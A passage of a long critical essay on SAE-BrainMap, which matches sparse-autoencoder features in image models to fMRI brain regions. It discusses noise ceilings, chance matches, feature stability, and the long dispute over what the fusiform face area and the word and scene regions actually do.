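The highest similarity was 0.76, which Mao and colleagues report in their abstract. This is the best score for the first participant across all six models, yet the best score they list for any single model with that participant is 0.644. The mismatch is a little puzzling because the two figures should be equal.

The average matters more. Across all voxels and all eight people, the correlation between a voxel and its best-matching unit averaged 0.24, even with every layer of every model to choose from. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two things have in common, so a typical voxel's best unit accounts for about 6% of the variation in that voxel's response across photographs.

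Some of the other 94% is noise. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* points out that a person's measured response varies when the same stimulus is repeated, partly because of breathing, attention and the scanner itself. This noise lowers a voxel's correlation with any unit, even one that represents exactly what the voxel does. The eighth participant had the lowest average match, 0.196, and Allen and colleagues report that this person moved more in the scanner and had a weaker signal relative to the noise.

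Researchers handle this with a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that a perfect model could reach. When someone sees the same photograph three times, any difference between the three responses counts as noise. Subtracting the variance of that noise from the total variance leaves the variance of the signal. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* gives this formula for the ceiling, here as a share of variance:

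NC = s² / (s² + 1/n)

Here s² is the signal variance divided by the noise variance, and n is the number of showings that the researchers average.

Suppose two invented voxels each have a best match, measured as a correlation, of 0.24 after three showings. In the first, signal makes up 20% of the variance in a single showing, so s² is 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.43. The best unit accounts for 6% of the variance out of a possible 43%, or about a seventh. In the second, signal makes up only 5%, so the ceiling is 0.14 and the same unit accounts for about two-fifths of the possible variance. The unit misses most of the first voxel's signal but could be quite a good match for the second.

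Mao and colleagues report no noise ceiling, so their average of 0.24 is hard to interpret. The dataset includes the figures needed to compute a ceiling for every voxel. Doing so would also make regions easier to compare, since a unit can correlate more with one region than another just because the scanner measured the first one better. Ceilings would not explain why a unit and a voxel agree.

### Luck and common causes

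One possible explanation is selection, since with so many units to choose from, some will correlate with a voxel by chance. If a unit and a voxel are unrelated, their correlation across 9,000 photographs will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√9,000, or 0.0105. The CLIP transformer has 12 layers of 12,288 units, 147,456 in all. The largest of that many draws from a bell curve is usually about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best of the unrelated units would reach about 0.047. Searching all five transformers, with about 737,000 units, would raise this only to 0.051.

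The average best match for the CLIP transformer was 0.233, about five times the score expected by chance, which is just under 0.05. Selection probably inflates that average somewhat, since Mao and colleagues chose and scored the units on the same photographs. In the worst case, where thousands of units are equally good, the inflation would also be just under 0.05. Choosing the units on half of the photographs and scoring them on the other half would remove this inflation.

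A common cause is harder to rule out. Suppose a voxel responds to human bodies and a unit responds to clothing. Both will be more active when a photograph contains people. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with the presence of people, and they share nothing else, their correlation with each other will be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is slightly higher than the average match in SAE-BrainMap. Using more photographs of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.25 more precise.

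Many properties of everyday photographs occur together. According to the title of one study, Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories "all provide plausible models" of responses in the brain's scene-selective areas. Fourier power describes the coarse and fine patterns of light and dark in an image. These patterns are very different from the objects in the image, but ordinary pictures may not be enough to decide which of the two explains the responses.

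Unusual pictures can help test a match because they can reveal larger differences between models. *A 7T fMRI dataset synthetic images* (Gifford, 2025) compared two models of the brain's responses on photographs like those used to fit them and on artificial images. The difference in the variance they explained peaked at 5 percentage points on the photographs and 10 on the artificial images. A supposed face feature could be tested with pictures that separate faces from people, such as bodies seen from behind and portraits cropped to the face.

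### The value before the feature switches on

Another weakness of SAE-BrainMap is that it computes similarities from the features' raw values, before the last step of the SAE's encoding. That step sets negative values to zero, so most features are off for any given picture. Mao and colleagues used the raw values because the standardised brain responses also include negative numbers.

The raw value varies across all the photographs, including those where the feature is off. If a feature is active on only a few photographs, the match between its raw value and a voxel can depend mostly on photographs where the feature contributes nothing to the SAE's output. For example, if the raw values follow a bell curve and the feature is active on 2% of photographs, the correlation between the raw value and the feature's output is only 0.29. Real features may have more extreme high values than a bell curve,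 which would raise that figure. Even so, a voxel could match the raw value fairly well but hardly match the feature's output at all.

Mao and colleagues, however, named each unit based on the five photographs that activated it most, which are at the other end of the scale. The match and the name can therefore rest on almost entirely different photographs. The researchers could check this by setting negative values to zero and recomputing the similarities.

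### The two checks

Looking at those five pictures is the first of two checks that Mao and colleagues offer. In the last layer of the CLIP transformer, the top pictures for the units that best matched the five category-selective regions did show faces, bodies, scenes, words and food. This is some evidence for the labels, but five photographs of smiling people would fit a unit for faces, skin or portraits equally well.

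The check failed for two of the other models: MAE, which learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, and SAM, which learned to outline objects. In their last layers, the units that best matched the body, scene and word regions responded to simple visual patterns instead. Mao and colleagues suggest that these layers need more low-level information, which is reasonable. But the best match for the brain's body region can then be a unit with no visible preference for bodies, so naming these units from the match alone would have given them the wrong names.

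The second check uses an encoding model, a regression that predicts each voxel's response from the activity of a whole layer. The regression gives each voxel a list of weights, and SAE-BrainMap gives it the direction of its matched unit. Mao and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair of voxels twice, once using their weights and once using their matched directions, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities. The correlation would be 1 if both methods ranked all the pairs in the same order.

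The paper treats the regression weights as the ground truth about what the voxels do, which seems too generous. The weights come from the same scans and the same layer as the matches, so they are not independent evidence, and predicting a voxel's response does not reveal the voxel's function. The regressions may also have been poor. A unit's raw value and the regression's prediction are both weighted sums of the layer's activity, so a well-fitted regression should predict a voxel at least as well as any single unit. But for the sixth model, a version of CLIP with an older design, the regression's predictions had an average similarity of only 0.19 to the voxels, while the best single units averaged 0.23. Part of this gap could arise if the regression's score came from new photographs.

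The two checks also gave conflicting results. The CLIP transformer passed the picture check, but its agreement with the regression weights was the lowest of the six models, at 0.19. MAE had the highest agreement, at 0.50, but failed the picture check for three of the five regions. At least one of the checks must be a poor guide to whether a unit should be named after a region.

### Confounds in scores for language models

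Researchers who compare language models with brains usually fit an encoding model and report how well it predicts brain activity. They have long argued about what this figure, known as a brain score, means. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that untrained networks could predict a significant amount of activity, though training improved the scores. Some researchers took results like this as a sign that the design of these networks is itself brain-like.

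Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, offer a much simpler explanation. They reanalysed three datasets from an influential study in which the language model GPT2-XL had scored very well. In the main dataset, people read short passages in a scanner, in two experiments. Earlier studies had set aside random sentences for testing, so the training data usually included a neighbour of each test sentence from the same passage. Because brain activity changes slowly, the two sentences had similar responses. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only which sentences were close together in time, with no information about language. It scored higher than GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

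They then held out whole passages for testing, which removes this shortcut. An untrained GPT2-XL could still predict some brain activity, but sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98% of that in one experiment and all of it in the other. For the trained model, those two features and a fixed list of numbers for each word accounted for 81% and 90% of the predicted activity in the two experiments. This result is less damaging because word meanings are a real part of language, but it suggests that the score is weak evidence of whether the model and the brain combine words in the same way.

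SAE-BrainMap avoids the timing problem because an image model receives only the photograph, not information about when a person saw it. The sentence-length problem is more relevant because photographs also have simple properties, such as brightness, clutter and the number of people. An untrained image model might carry information about some of these properties, but Mao and colleagues did not test one.

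*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applies stricter tests than earlier work. A model had to beat several controls, including random features of the same size and its own features shifted in time, and also reproduce the pattern of similarities that one brain recording has with another. A result had to pass every test to count, which is a very high bar. None of the 146 combined results passed, although many had looked positive on looser criteria. Repeated recordings in one dataset passed the brain-to-brain comparison, so the test can detect real similarity. In another dataset, recordings from different people failed it, so a model's failure there is weak evidence against the model.

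Other evidence suggests that the similarity between language models and brain activity is more than an artefact. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models could predict brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French, so the effect isn't limited to one dataset. It also concluded that the scores reveal less about shared computation than researchers had thought. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their general ability to model language. They did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that had kept the similarity. If brain scores reflected only sentence length and timing, removing the similarity should have done little harm. The training may have lowered both brain scores and task performance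 by removing knowledge of word meanings, but even then the similarity would be more than an artefact.

### Stronger tests of a match

A first step for SAE-BrainMap would be to repeat the whole procedure, including training new SAEs, on an image model with random weights. If the face region's best match were 0.20 in the random network and 0.24 in the trained one, most of the match would not depend on what the model had learned.

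A second test is the margin between a unit's correlation with one region and its correlation with the next closest. A unit whose correlation is 0.30 with the face region and 0.29 with the body region is a poor candidate for the name "face feature". Such near ties are a risk because Mao and colleagues found that the units closest to these two regions had similar patterns of similarity across the brain. They attribute this to selectivity for human faces and bodies, but a preference for people in general would also explain it. With 9,000 photographs, a margin of 0.05 would be too large to be chance, but it would still need correcting for noise.

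SAEs may help to find differences between brain regions. *Back to the Feature* used recordings from electrodes in the brains of people listening to a story. When the researchers examined the raw dimensions of a language model, brain regions seemed to depend on much the same information. When they used SAE features, different regions depended on different features. They concluded that the regions had seemed alike because the raw dimensions each mixed several meanings.

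The match should also hold for other people. Mao and colleagues chose units separately for each of the eight participants. A stricter test would choose a unit using one person's scans and then score that same unit on the other seven. The test could use every picture those seven people saw, because a model can process any photograph. One person's face region could also serve as a benchmark for another's, but this requires photographs that both have seen. According to *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, the eight participants had only 872 photographs in common. That is enough to test a unit already chosen, but not to search for one, because the best of 147,456 unrelated units would reach a correlation of about 0.15 by chance.

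Finally, the feature should reappear in a second training run. SAEs start from random weights, and different starting points can produce different sets of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other. Some of the features without a counterpart still had good descriptions, so a convincing name doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with the image model DINOv2, where paired features from repeated runs had an average similarity of only about 0.5.

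Mao and colleagues' features may be more stable, because stability depends on the type of SAE. The unstable SAEs in both of these studies keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero, a design called TopK. SAE-BrainMap uses the older design, which penalises the sum of the values. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. With the older design, 76% to 81% of features reappeared in nearly every run and fewer than 1% almost never did. With a typical TopK setting, the figures were 52% and 10%. However, the older design reconstructed the model's activity less accurately.

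This evidence isn't settled. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that another team found TopK to be the more consistent design. They also tested Fel and colleagues' proposed remedy, which restricts each feature to a blend of data points. It had seemed to make dictionaries much more stable, but all the runs had started from the same dictionary. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run a different start, the restricted SAEs ended up less alike than ordinary ones. The simplest check for SAE-BrainMap is to retrain the SAEs with new starting weights and see whether the face region still matches the same feature.

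If a feature isn't stable across training runs, the match might still hold for a group of features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie in a part of the model's activity that is similar from run to run, even though each SAE divides it up differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) sorted the meaning-related features of two language models into five kinds, such as emotional and spatial. Before looking at the results, they used earlier brain research to predict which regions each kind would match best. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also tested on stories that they had not used for fitting, compared the features with random ones of equal variance, and varied the size of the dictionary. This is much better evidence than a single best match, but it supports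 a name for a group of thousands of features and is only weak evidence for naming any one of them.

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, worked in the opposite direction, using SAE features to interpret groups of voxels. They first tested the method on two groups that researchers had already interpreted, one sensitive to how hard a sentence is to process and the other to how abstract it is, and it recovered both interpretations. They then applied it to a group that nobody had interpreted and found that it responded to content about people. They also included surprisal, a simple rival predictor that measures how unexpected each word is. Surprisal alone predicted responses in the frontal language regions relatively well.

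## What the brain's face region does

If a feature is called a "face feature" because it matches the fusiform face area (FFA), that name is only as accurate as the region's own, however close the match. This is the label premise, and the FFA is the best case for it. Neuroscientists have studied the region for almost thirty years, and its response to faces is one of the most reliable findings in their field, but they still disagree about what the region does.

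### How the region got its name

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at photographs of faces and of common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus, a long fold of the cortex, was significantly more active for the faces. The comparison could not show why, because faces are also alive and human, and people may pay more attention to them than to household objects.

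The team therefore used the contrast only to find the area in each person, then ran new tests inside it. In one group of five people, the area responded more to black-and-white face images than to scrambled versions, and more to faces than to houses. In another group of five, it responded more to faces with the hair covered than to human hands. Hands are also alive and human, so a region for living or human things should have responded to both. The area still responded more to faces when people had to watch for repeated pictures, which made them attend closely to the hands as well. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that the region is selectively involved in perceiving faces.

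McCarthy, Puce and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus* (1997) by comparing faces with flowers. Flowers activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain when shown among meaningless shapes, but produced no extra activity there when shown among ordinary objects. Faces and flowers activated large, partly overlapping areas, and only a smaller area, mostly on the right, was specific to faces.

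In later experiments, the FFA has usually responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in a review also titled *The fusiform face area*, argue that face perception has its own specialised network in the cortex, which few if any other cognitive functions share. But the FFA still responds to other objects, and much of the later argument is about what that weaker response means.

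### Expertise, patterns and shape

The psychologist Isabel Gauthier and colleagues proposed that the FFA helps people tell apart similar-looking members of any category they know well. On their account, faces activate the region most because nearly everyone is an expert on faces. Most people can tell a great many human faces apart but would struggle to do the same with sheep.

To test this, Gauthier's team taught people to identify individual Greebles, invented creature-like objects that share the same basic arrangement of parts. The FFA's preference for upright over inverted Greebles was stronger in trained people than in untrained people. The team later found that the region responded more to cars in car experts and more to birds in bird experts. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* adds chess and Digimon cartoon characters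 to the list. The 1997 comparison with hands does not rule out this account, because people watching for a repeated hand have to make fine distinctions, but few of them have had much practice at telling hands apart.

One reply is that Greebles look somewhat like faces, so the training may have taught people to use their face-processing system on them. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* addresses this question. This explanation is somewhat plausible for Greebles and perhaps for birds, which have faces, but it is hard to apply to a chessboard.

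Another reply concerns behavioural evidence. People are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces, and Diamond and Carey reported a similar drop in performance when dog experts tried to recognise upside-down dogs. Some researchers took this as a sign that expertise and face recognition share a mechanism. *Beyond perceptual expertise*, a critical review of that idea, notes that Robbins and McKone later failed to replicate the dog result.

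Patients provide a more direct test. Constantin Rezlescu and colleagues reported in 2014 that two people who could no longer recognise faces after brain damage could still learn to identify Greebles normally. If both skills depended on the same tissue, the damage should have impaired both. A defender of the expertise account could answer that these patients learned the Greebles in some other way. Still, the region generally responds less to cars in car experts than it does to faces, so expertise probably explains some, but not most, of what the region does.

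In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues questioned whether a region's strongest response reveals what it represents. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, several kinds of manufactured object and scrambled pictures. They treated the responses across a large part of the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the fusiform gyrus, as a pattern instead of averaging over voxels. They split each person's data in half and checked whether a category's pattern in one half was more similar to its own pattern in the other half than to the patterns for other categories. It usually was, even after they removed the voxels that responded most to the category they were trying to identify. They could also tell the other categories apart using only the voxels that responded most to faces.

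The experiment is good evidence that information about faces extends well beyond the FFA and that the FFA holds information about many other things, but it does not show that the brain uses all of this information. Kanwisher and Yovel's claim about a specialised network concerns what the tissue does with faces, so a successful readout of shoes doesn't settle it. However, they assign face perception to a network, not to the FFA alone. *Predicting Performances on Processing and Memorizing East Asian Faces from Brain Activities* describes a broad consensus that face processing involves several interacting regions, including three core regions, one of which is the FFA. A name such as "the face area" can therefore attribute to one region what several do together.

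A third group of researchers explains the region's preference by shape. In 2020, Pinglei Bao, Doris Tsao and colleagues ran pictures of objects through an image-recognition network and found the two directions along which its activity varied most. One went from animate to inanimate, the other from stubby to spiky. They then examined the visual cortex of macaques and found patches that responded most to objects from different quarters of this two-dimensional space. The known face patches responded most to objects that were both animate and stubby. The map also implied that there should be patches for stubby inanimate objects, which nobody had described. The team found them, which is strong evidence for the map.

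If the same is true of the human FFA, the region represents a position in a space of object shapes, and faces are the most familiar things in that position. But shape and category go together in most pictures, so their effects are hard to separate. In 2023, Elahe Yargholi and Hans Op de Beeck chose pictures in which the two varied independently and found that category affected responses in the human visual cortex more than shape did. The monkey result may depend partly on which pictures the team used, or human and monkey brains may differ.

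One way to test these accounts is to look for something other than a face that activates the FFA just as strongly. N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues did this by computer in 2021. They fitted encoding models, built on artificial neural networks, to people's brain responses to a fairly small set of photographs. The models predicted the FFA's response to new pictures better than experts did. The team then used the models to search very large image collections for the pictures that should activate the FFA most, and to generate new images that should do the same. Every top image for the FFA was unmistakably a face.

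This is strong evidence against the idea that faces only seem special because researchers have tried so few alternatives. If the region preferred round animate shapes in general, we might expect a curled-up cat or a plush toy to rank near the top. But the ranking consists of predictions, which could be wrong for pictures very unlike the ones used to fit the models. The search also does little to test the expertise account, since the models were fitted to data from people with no special training with Greebles or cars. And because it concerns the strongest responses, it doesn't show what the weaker ones mean.

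### Stimulating the region

All of those experiments recorded responses, but electrical stimulation comes closer to showing the region's causal role. Doctors place electrodes on or in the brains of some people with severe epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. Researchers can also pass a weak current through these electrodes and ask what changes.

Allison, Ginter and colleagues studied 24 such patients in *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*. Small areas of the fusiform and neighbouring gyri produced a distinctive electrical signal for faces but not for cars or butterflies. Stimulating the same areas often left patients temporarily unable to name familiar faces. This suggests that the areas matter for recognition, though patients could also have recognised a face but been unable to find the name.

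Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, studied one patient in more detail. They located face-selective sites in the right fusiform gyrus with both fMRI and electrodes, then stimulated them while the patient looked at a real face. The face appeared distorted, but other objects looked normal. Faces were unaffected when the researchers only pretended to stimulate or when they used nearby electrodes that were not face-selective. The patient also had no significant trouble naming famous faces on a computer screen during stimulation. In this patient, stimulation changed how a face looked without preventing the patient from naming it, which is almost the opposite of what Allison and colleagues often saw.

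In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) report that stimulating face-selective sites made their patient see parts of faces on things that had none, such as a box. Discover Magazine's *Facephenes* argues that disrupting the FFA had already shown that the region is needed for normal face perception, and that this result suggests activity there is enough to produce a face-like experience. The article also notes that the patient of Parvizi and colleagues reported no phantom faces, and that the reason for the difference is unclear.

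These results are the best evidence that the region does something with faces, but they have limits. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human* describes stimulation at 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 of them face-selective. Stimulating some, but not all, of the face-selective sites led patients to report distorted faces. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because they had too little time and equipment at the bedside for a well-controlled experiment.

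The effect of stimulation also depends on the side of the brain. In ten patients with electrodes on one side or the other, only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. Stimulating strongly face-selective sites on the left produced visual effects unrelated to faces, such as flashes of light. So two sites in the human brain can both respond selectively to faces yet have different effects when stimulated.

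Electrical stimulation also affects brain tissue away from the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient with electrodes in several face-selective regions. Stimulating any of four regions reduced face-selective activity in others, including some on the opposite side of the brain. When stimulation makes a face look distorted, the cause could therefore be a disturbance of the whole network. Recognition in particular seems to involve regions other than the FFA, because stimulating face-selective regions behind and in front of it has temporarily stopped some patients from recognising individual faces.

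The right FFA very probably contributes to how faces look, but the evidence that it identifies people is weaker. Stimulation also cannot easily rule out other functions, because the patients viewed only a few kinds of object and usually had only to say whether something looked odd. If the region also helped people judge whether a dog is friendly, these tests would not have detected it.

### Is "face" the right kind of description?

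The rival accounts, based on expertise and shape, are still answers to the usual question of what sort of stimulus the region is for. In *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025) think this is the wrong question. They have worked on category-selective regions themselves and do not dispute that the effects are robust. They argue that the visual cortex is organised around behaviour, such as social interaction, navigation or handling objects, and that its regions represent whatever visual properties are relevant to that behaviour.

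Defenders of category-selective regions often say that the brain has a face region because faces matter so much for dealing with other people. Ritchie and colleagues reply that if social behaviour explains why the region exists, it is simpler to describe the region by that behaviour, with faces as one source of relevant information among many.

They illustrate this with a jogger who meets a woman walking a dog. To get past safely, the jogger may need to notice where the woman is looking, how firmly she holds the leash and whether the grass is wet. Researchers would usually put these in different categories, but all of them matter for the same action. If the jogger stops to pet the dog instead, the woman's gaze and the dog's mood matter more and the grass matters less. One behaviour can therefore depend on many kinds of visual property, and the importance of each property changes with the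 person's goal. Defining a brain region by a category of stimulus doesn't account very well for either fact.

Ritchie and colleagues doubt that the brain has to categorise things before it can act on them. A person can see that an unfamiliar object is rigid before touching it, and may find out what it is only by handling it.

They also object to the evidence. A localizer compares only a few categories, whose averages can be far apart even when no boundary divides the full population. If someone measured only jockeys and basketball players, height would seem to come in two kinds. Ritchie and colleagues extend this criticism to studies of people with face blindness, who usually turn out to have trouble with other objects too when tested systematically. This weakens the general case for treating face perception as separate, though even a few clear cases of problems confined to faces would show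 that it can fail by itself.

An fMRI analysis of three people who had looked at pictures of 720 kinds of object, from a collection called THINGS, shows what broader sampling does. In a face-selective region of the fusiform gyrus, responses to nine face concepts and nine object concepts showed the usual large difference. Across all 720 concepts, however, the responses formed a single skewed distribution, with one peak, a tail of stronger responses and no separate group for faces. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included some faces, but also animals and body parts.

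This result is useful, but the smooth curve is weaker evidence of a graded response than it may seem, because the plot shows one response per concept and each concept in THINGS covers about a dozen pictures. Suppose a region gives a response of 2 to any picture with a visible face and 1 to any other picture. The average is then 2 for "woman" if all twelve pictures show a face, 1.75 for "dog" if nine do, 1.5 for "hat" if six do, about 1.17 for "guitar" if two do, and 1 for "brick" if none do. Across hundreds of concepts, such averages could form a smooth slope even though the region responds to each picture in an all-or-nothing way. Animals may score so highly because pictures of them tend to include their faces.

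Marieke Mur and colleagues avoided this averaging in 2012 by measuring the FFA's response to each of 96 individual pictures. The faces ranked almost perfectly above everything else. Responses varied within both groups, but they also stepped down at the boundary between faces and other pictures. Ritchie and colleagues would object that researchers choose small sets like this with the familiar categories in mind, and 96 pictures do leave a lot out. The best test would combine the two designs by scoring thousands of individual pictures for visible faces and looking for a step in the FFA's response.

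Some research on THINGS also favours the older view. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) measured how strongly hundreds of THINGS categories engaged highly selective components of the brain's response in three people. They confirmed robust selectivity for faces, bodies and scenes under this broad sampling. They also found previously unreported selectivity for other categories, and a small number of mainly semantic properties explained how the categories ranked on the measure.

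Even if the smooth curve is exactly right, it does not favour the behavioural account over the others, because a region for animate, stubby shapes would also respond most to faces and quite strongly to animals. Ritchie and colleagues' distinctive claim is that responses change with a person's goals, but they acknowledge that the THINGS participants did only one task. Testing the claim requires people to view the same pictures with different goals. They cite one result that comes close, in which people trained to read fonts made of face or scene images came to respond more strongly to those fonts in left-hemisphere areas associated with reading. What someone uses a face for can therefore affect which part of the cortex responds to it. But this followed special training, and it does not show that the FFA changes its role when someone's goal changes in the moment.

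Ritchie and colleagues propose a code with many dimensions, each relevant to some kind of behaviour, instead of separate category regions. The dimensions extend across large parts of the visual cortex, but in some places only a few of them drive the response, and localizers find those places. This would reconcile Haxby's distributed patterns with Kanwisher's face area. It would also make the region's weaker responses part of the code instead of noise around a response to faces.

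In *Visual cortex through the lens of language*, a commentary published with the article, Wen and Bi (2025) support the move from categories to behaviour. They cite earlier work, co-authored by Bi, in which the arrangement of visual features in this part of the brain reflected their relevance to fight-or-flight responses, navigation and handling objects. But they add that people do countless things, from eating to celebrating festivals, so a theory has to specify which behaviours shape the cortex. They suggest language. Nine-month-old infants who see several animals form a category when they hear a new noun with each one, but not when they hear a tone or a phrase without a new noun.

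Their question about priorities points to a real weakness in the theory, because almost any pattern of responses will fit if researchers can choose the behaviour after seeing the response. Ritchie and colleagues try to prevent this by limiting the theory to broad classes of natural behaviour, as animal researchers do with foraging or threat detection. Other commentators asked how far the new framework differs from category selectivity. Ritchie and colleagues reply that these issues are important and that much theoretical and experimental work remains. It is reasonable to doubt that the frameworks differ much, because faces are so important in social life that a region for social interaction and a region for faces would respond alike in most experiments. Changing the goal should distinguish the two, as should showing a socially important stimulus without a face, such as a beckoning hand.

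### Which names survive the dispute

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the FFA responds more to faces than to other common categories, that the effect is reliable, and that researchers can find the region in nearly everyone. They disagree about whether its function is to process faces and whether it has other functions too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Visual Cognitive Neuroscience* similarly describes the responses of category-selective regions as reliable and selective but lists the specificity of their functions among the field's debates.

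This disagreement also applies to any model feature that matches the FFA. The accounts differ on what else such a feature should respond to, so testing it with a few well-chosen pictures could help to tell the accounts apart.

| If the FFA's role is | A matching feature should also respond to | Pictures that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving faces | Very little | Faces cropped from the body; people seen from behind |
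| Telling apart members of familiar categories | Whatever the model has learned to sort finely | Dog breeds or car models with no face in view |
| Representing animate, stubby shapes | Rounded animals, and perhaps rounded objects | Curled-up animals with the face hidden |
| Supporting social interaction | Gestures, postures and animals | A beckoning hand; two people turned towards each other |

The five top pictures that Mao and colleagues relied on are not evidence for one row over another, because photographs of people would fit all four. The expertise row may apply to image models, since Prince and colleagues found that silencing face-preferring units made one model worse at recognising dog breeds. The row on social interaction is harder to apply because an image model that receives only a photograph has no changing goals. A feature inside it could at most match the region's response under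 one task.

Haxby's account raises a different problem about how to interpret an inactive feature. If information about faces is spread across many features, the one that best matches the FFA may be inactive while the model still represents a face elsewhere, so someone watching only that feature would miss the face.

On every one of these accounts, the region "responds most to faces", and a researcher can check whether the feature does too. "Detects faces" is a stronger claim, because a detector must stay inactive when there is no face. Suppose a feature has the region's twofold preference. Its activity averages 2 on photographs with a face and 1 on the rest, and is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 0.4. Counting any value above 1.5 as a face would catch 89% of the faces and wrongly flag 11% of the other photographs. If one photograph in ten contains a face,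 slightly more than half of the flagged photographs will have no face.

The label "recognises people" makes an even stronger claim. A feature that recognises someone has to respond alike to different photographs of that person and differently to another person of the same age, in the same pose and light. Researchers define the FFA by comparing its responses to faces and objects, and that comparison cannot show whether the region does this. Parvizi and colleagues' patient kept naming famous faces while the current distorted how a face looked. A researcher who wants to give a model feature this label would have to test it on many photographs of each of many people, even if the feature matched the FFA.

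## Brain regions named for words, scenes and food

The names of the five brain regions that Mao and colleagues used are not equally well supported. Neuroscientists have studied the word region since 2000 and have evidence from a patient that it matters for reading. Three groups described the food regions only in 2022 and 2023, and members of one of those groups have since reported a result that makes the name doubtful. Someone who sees only a feature's borrowed label cannot tell how well supported the region's name is.

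### The word region

In 2000, Laurent Cohen, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed that a patch of the left fusiform gyrus, which they called the visual word form area (VWFA), recognises written words at an early stage of reading. They showed people words to the left or right of where they were looking. Each side of the visual field projects first to the opposite half of the brain, yet the same patch on the left responded to words on both sides. The team also tested two patients with damage to the fibres connecting the backs of the two hemispheres. Words shown on the left did not activate the patch in these patients, who had trouble reading them.

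Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin objected in 2003, in a paper that called the area a myth. They showed that the patch is also active when people name colours or pictures, repeat spoken words or read Braille by touch, none of which requires recognising a printed word. They added that nobody had reported a patient with damage only to this patch and problems only with written words. They think the region contributes to several functions, depending on which other areas it is working with, so their objection to its name is the same as Poldrack's complaint about selectivity.

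Cohen and Dehaene replied in 2004 that a region can be specialised for words without responding only to words. By specialised they meant that learning to read has changed how the region processes letters so that, for example, it treats "TABLE" and "table" alike. They also argued that the region lies in nearly the same place in every reader. They left open whether its voxels respond selectively to writing, which is the question most of Price and Devlin's tasks address.

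Two years later, Raphaël Gaillard and colleagues described a patient whose case nearly filled the gap Price and Devlin had pointed out. To treat epilepsy, surgeons had removed a small piece of cortex next to the patient's word region. Afterwards the patient read slowly and with difficulty but could still recognise faces and name objects. This is strong evidence that the area matters for reading, though it comes from one person.

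More recent scans partly support both sides. In 2023, Minye Zhan and colleagues scanned bilingual readers at high resolution and found that the region consists of several small patches that are highly selective for writing. People who read both English and Chinese also had patches that responded to Chinese characters and to faces. In 2024, Jin Li, Kelly Hiersche and Zeynep Saygin located the region separately in each person and tested it with many kinds of pictures and sounds. It responded much more to written words than to other pictures. It was also the only category-selective visual region in the study that responded to spoken language, as Price and Devlin would expect, but it responded less to spoken language than to pictures of things other than words.

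It is therefore reasonable to name the region after writing, as long as the name isn't taken to mean that the region does nothing else. A matching feature in an image model could respond to letters, to any pattern of short strokes, or to the signs and pages on which writing usually appears. Testing the feature on pictures of real words, random letters and an unfamiliar alphabet would help to distinguish these possibilities.

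### The scene region

The best-known scene region is the parahippocampal place area (PPA). Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher described it in 1998 and argued that it responds to the layout of the surrounding space. An empty room activated it as strongly as the same room with furniture, while the furniture on a blank background produced less than half the response.

Moshe Bar and Elissa Aminoff proposed in 2003 that the area deals with context, meaning associations between objects that usually occur together. They found that pictures of single objects strongly linked to one setting activated it more than pictures of objects that could be anywhere. Layout alone does not easily explain this difference, though an object linked to one setting might also make people imagine that place.

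Other researchers connect the scene regions with navigation. Ritchie and colleagues, in their critique of category-selectivity, cite studies in which these regions represented the typical arrangement of objects, how distant and open a scene is, and where a person could move through it. This information would help someone find their way, but it would also help them recognise a kitchen. Coarse patterns of light and dark can explain some of the responses too.

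These accounts agree that ordinary photographs of streets and rooms activate the region, so the borrowed label "scene feature" is safe as a description of what a feature responds to. "Navigation feature" would be a poor label in an image model that only classifies photographs, because the model doesn't navigate, even though the feature might carry information about where a person could walk.

### How three groups found a response to food

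Earlier searches for a food region had little success. In 1999, Paul Downing and Nancy Kanwisher compared textures of food with similar textures of other things and found no stronger response to the food. The three groups that later succeeded all analysed the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Mao and colleagues also used.

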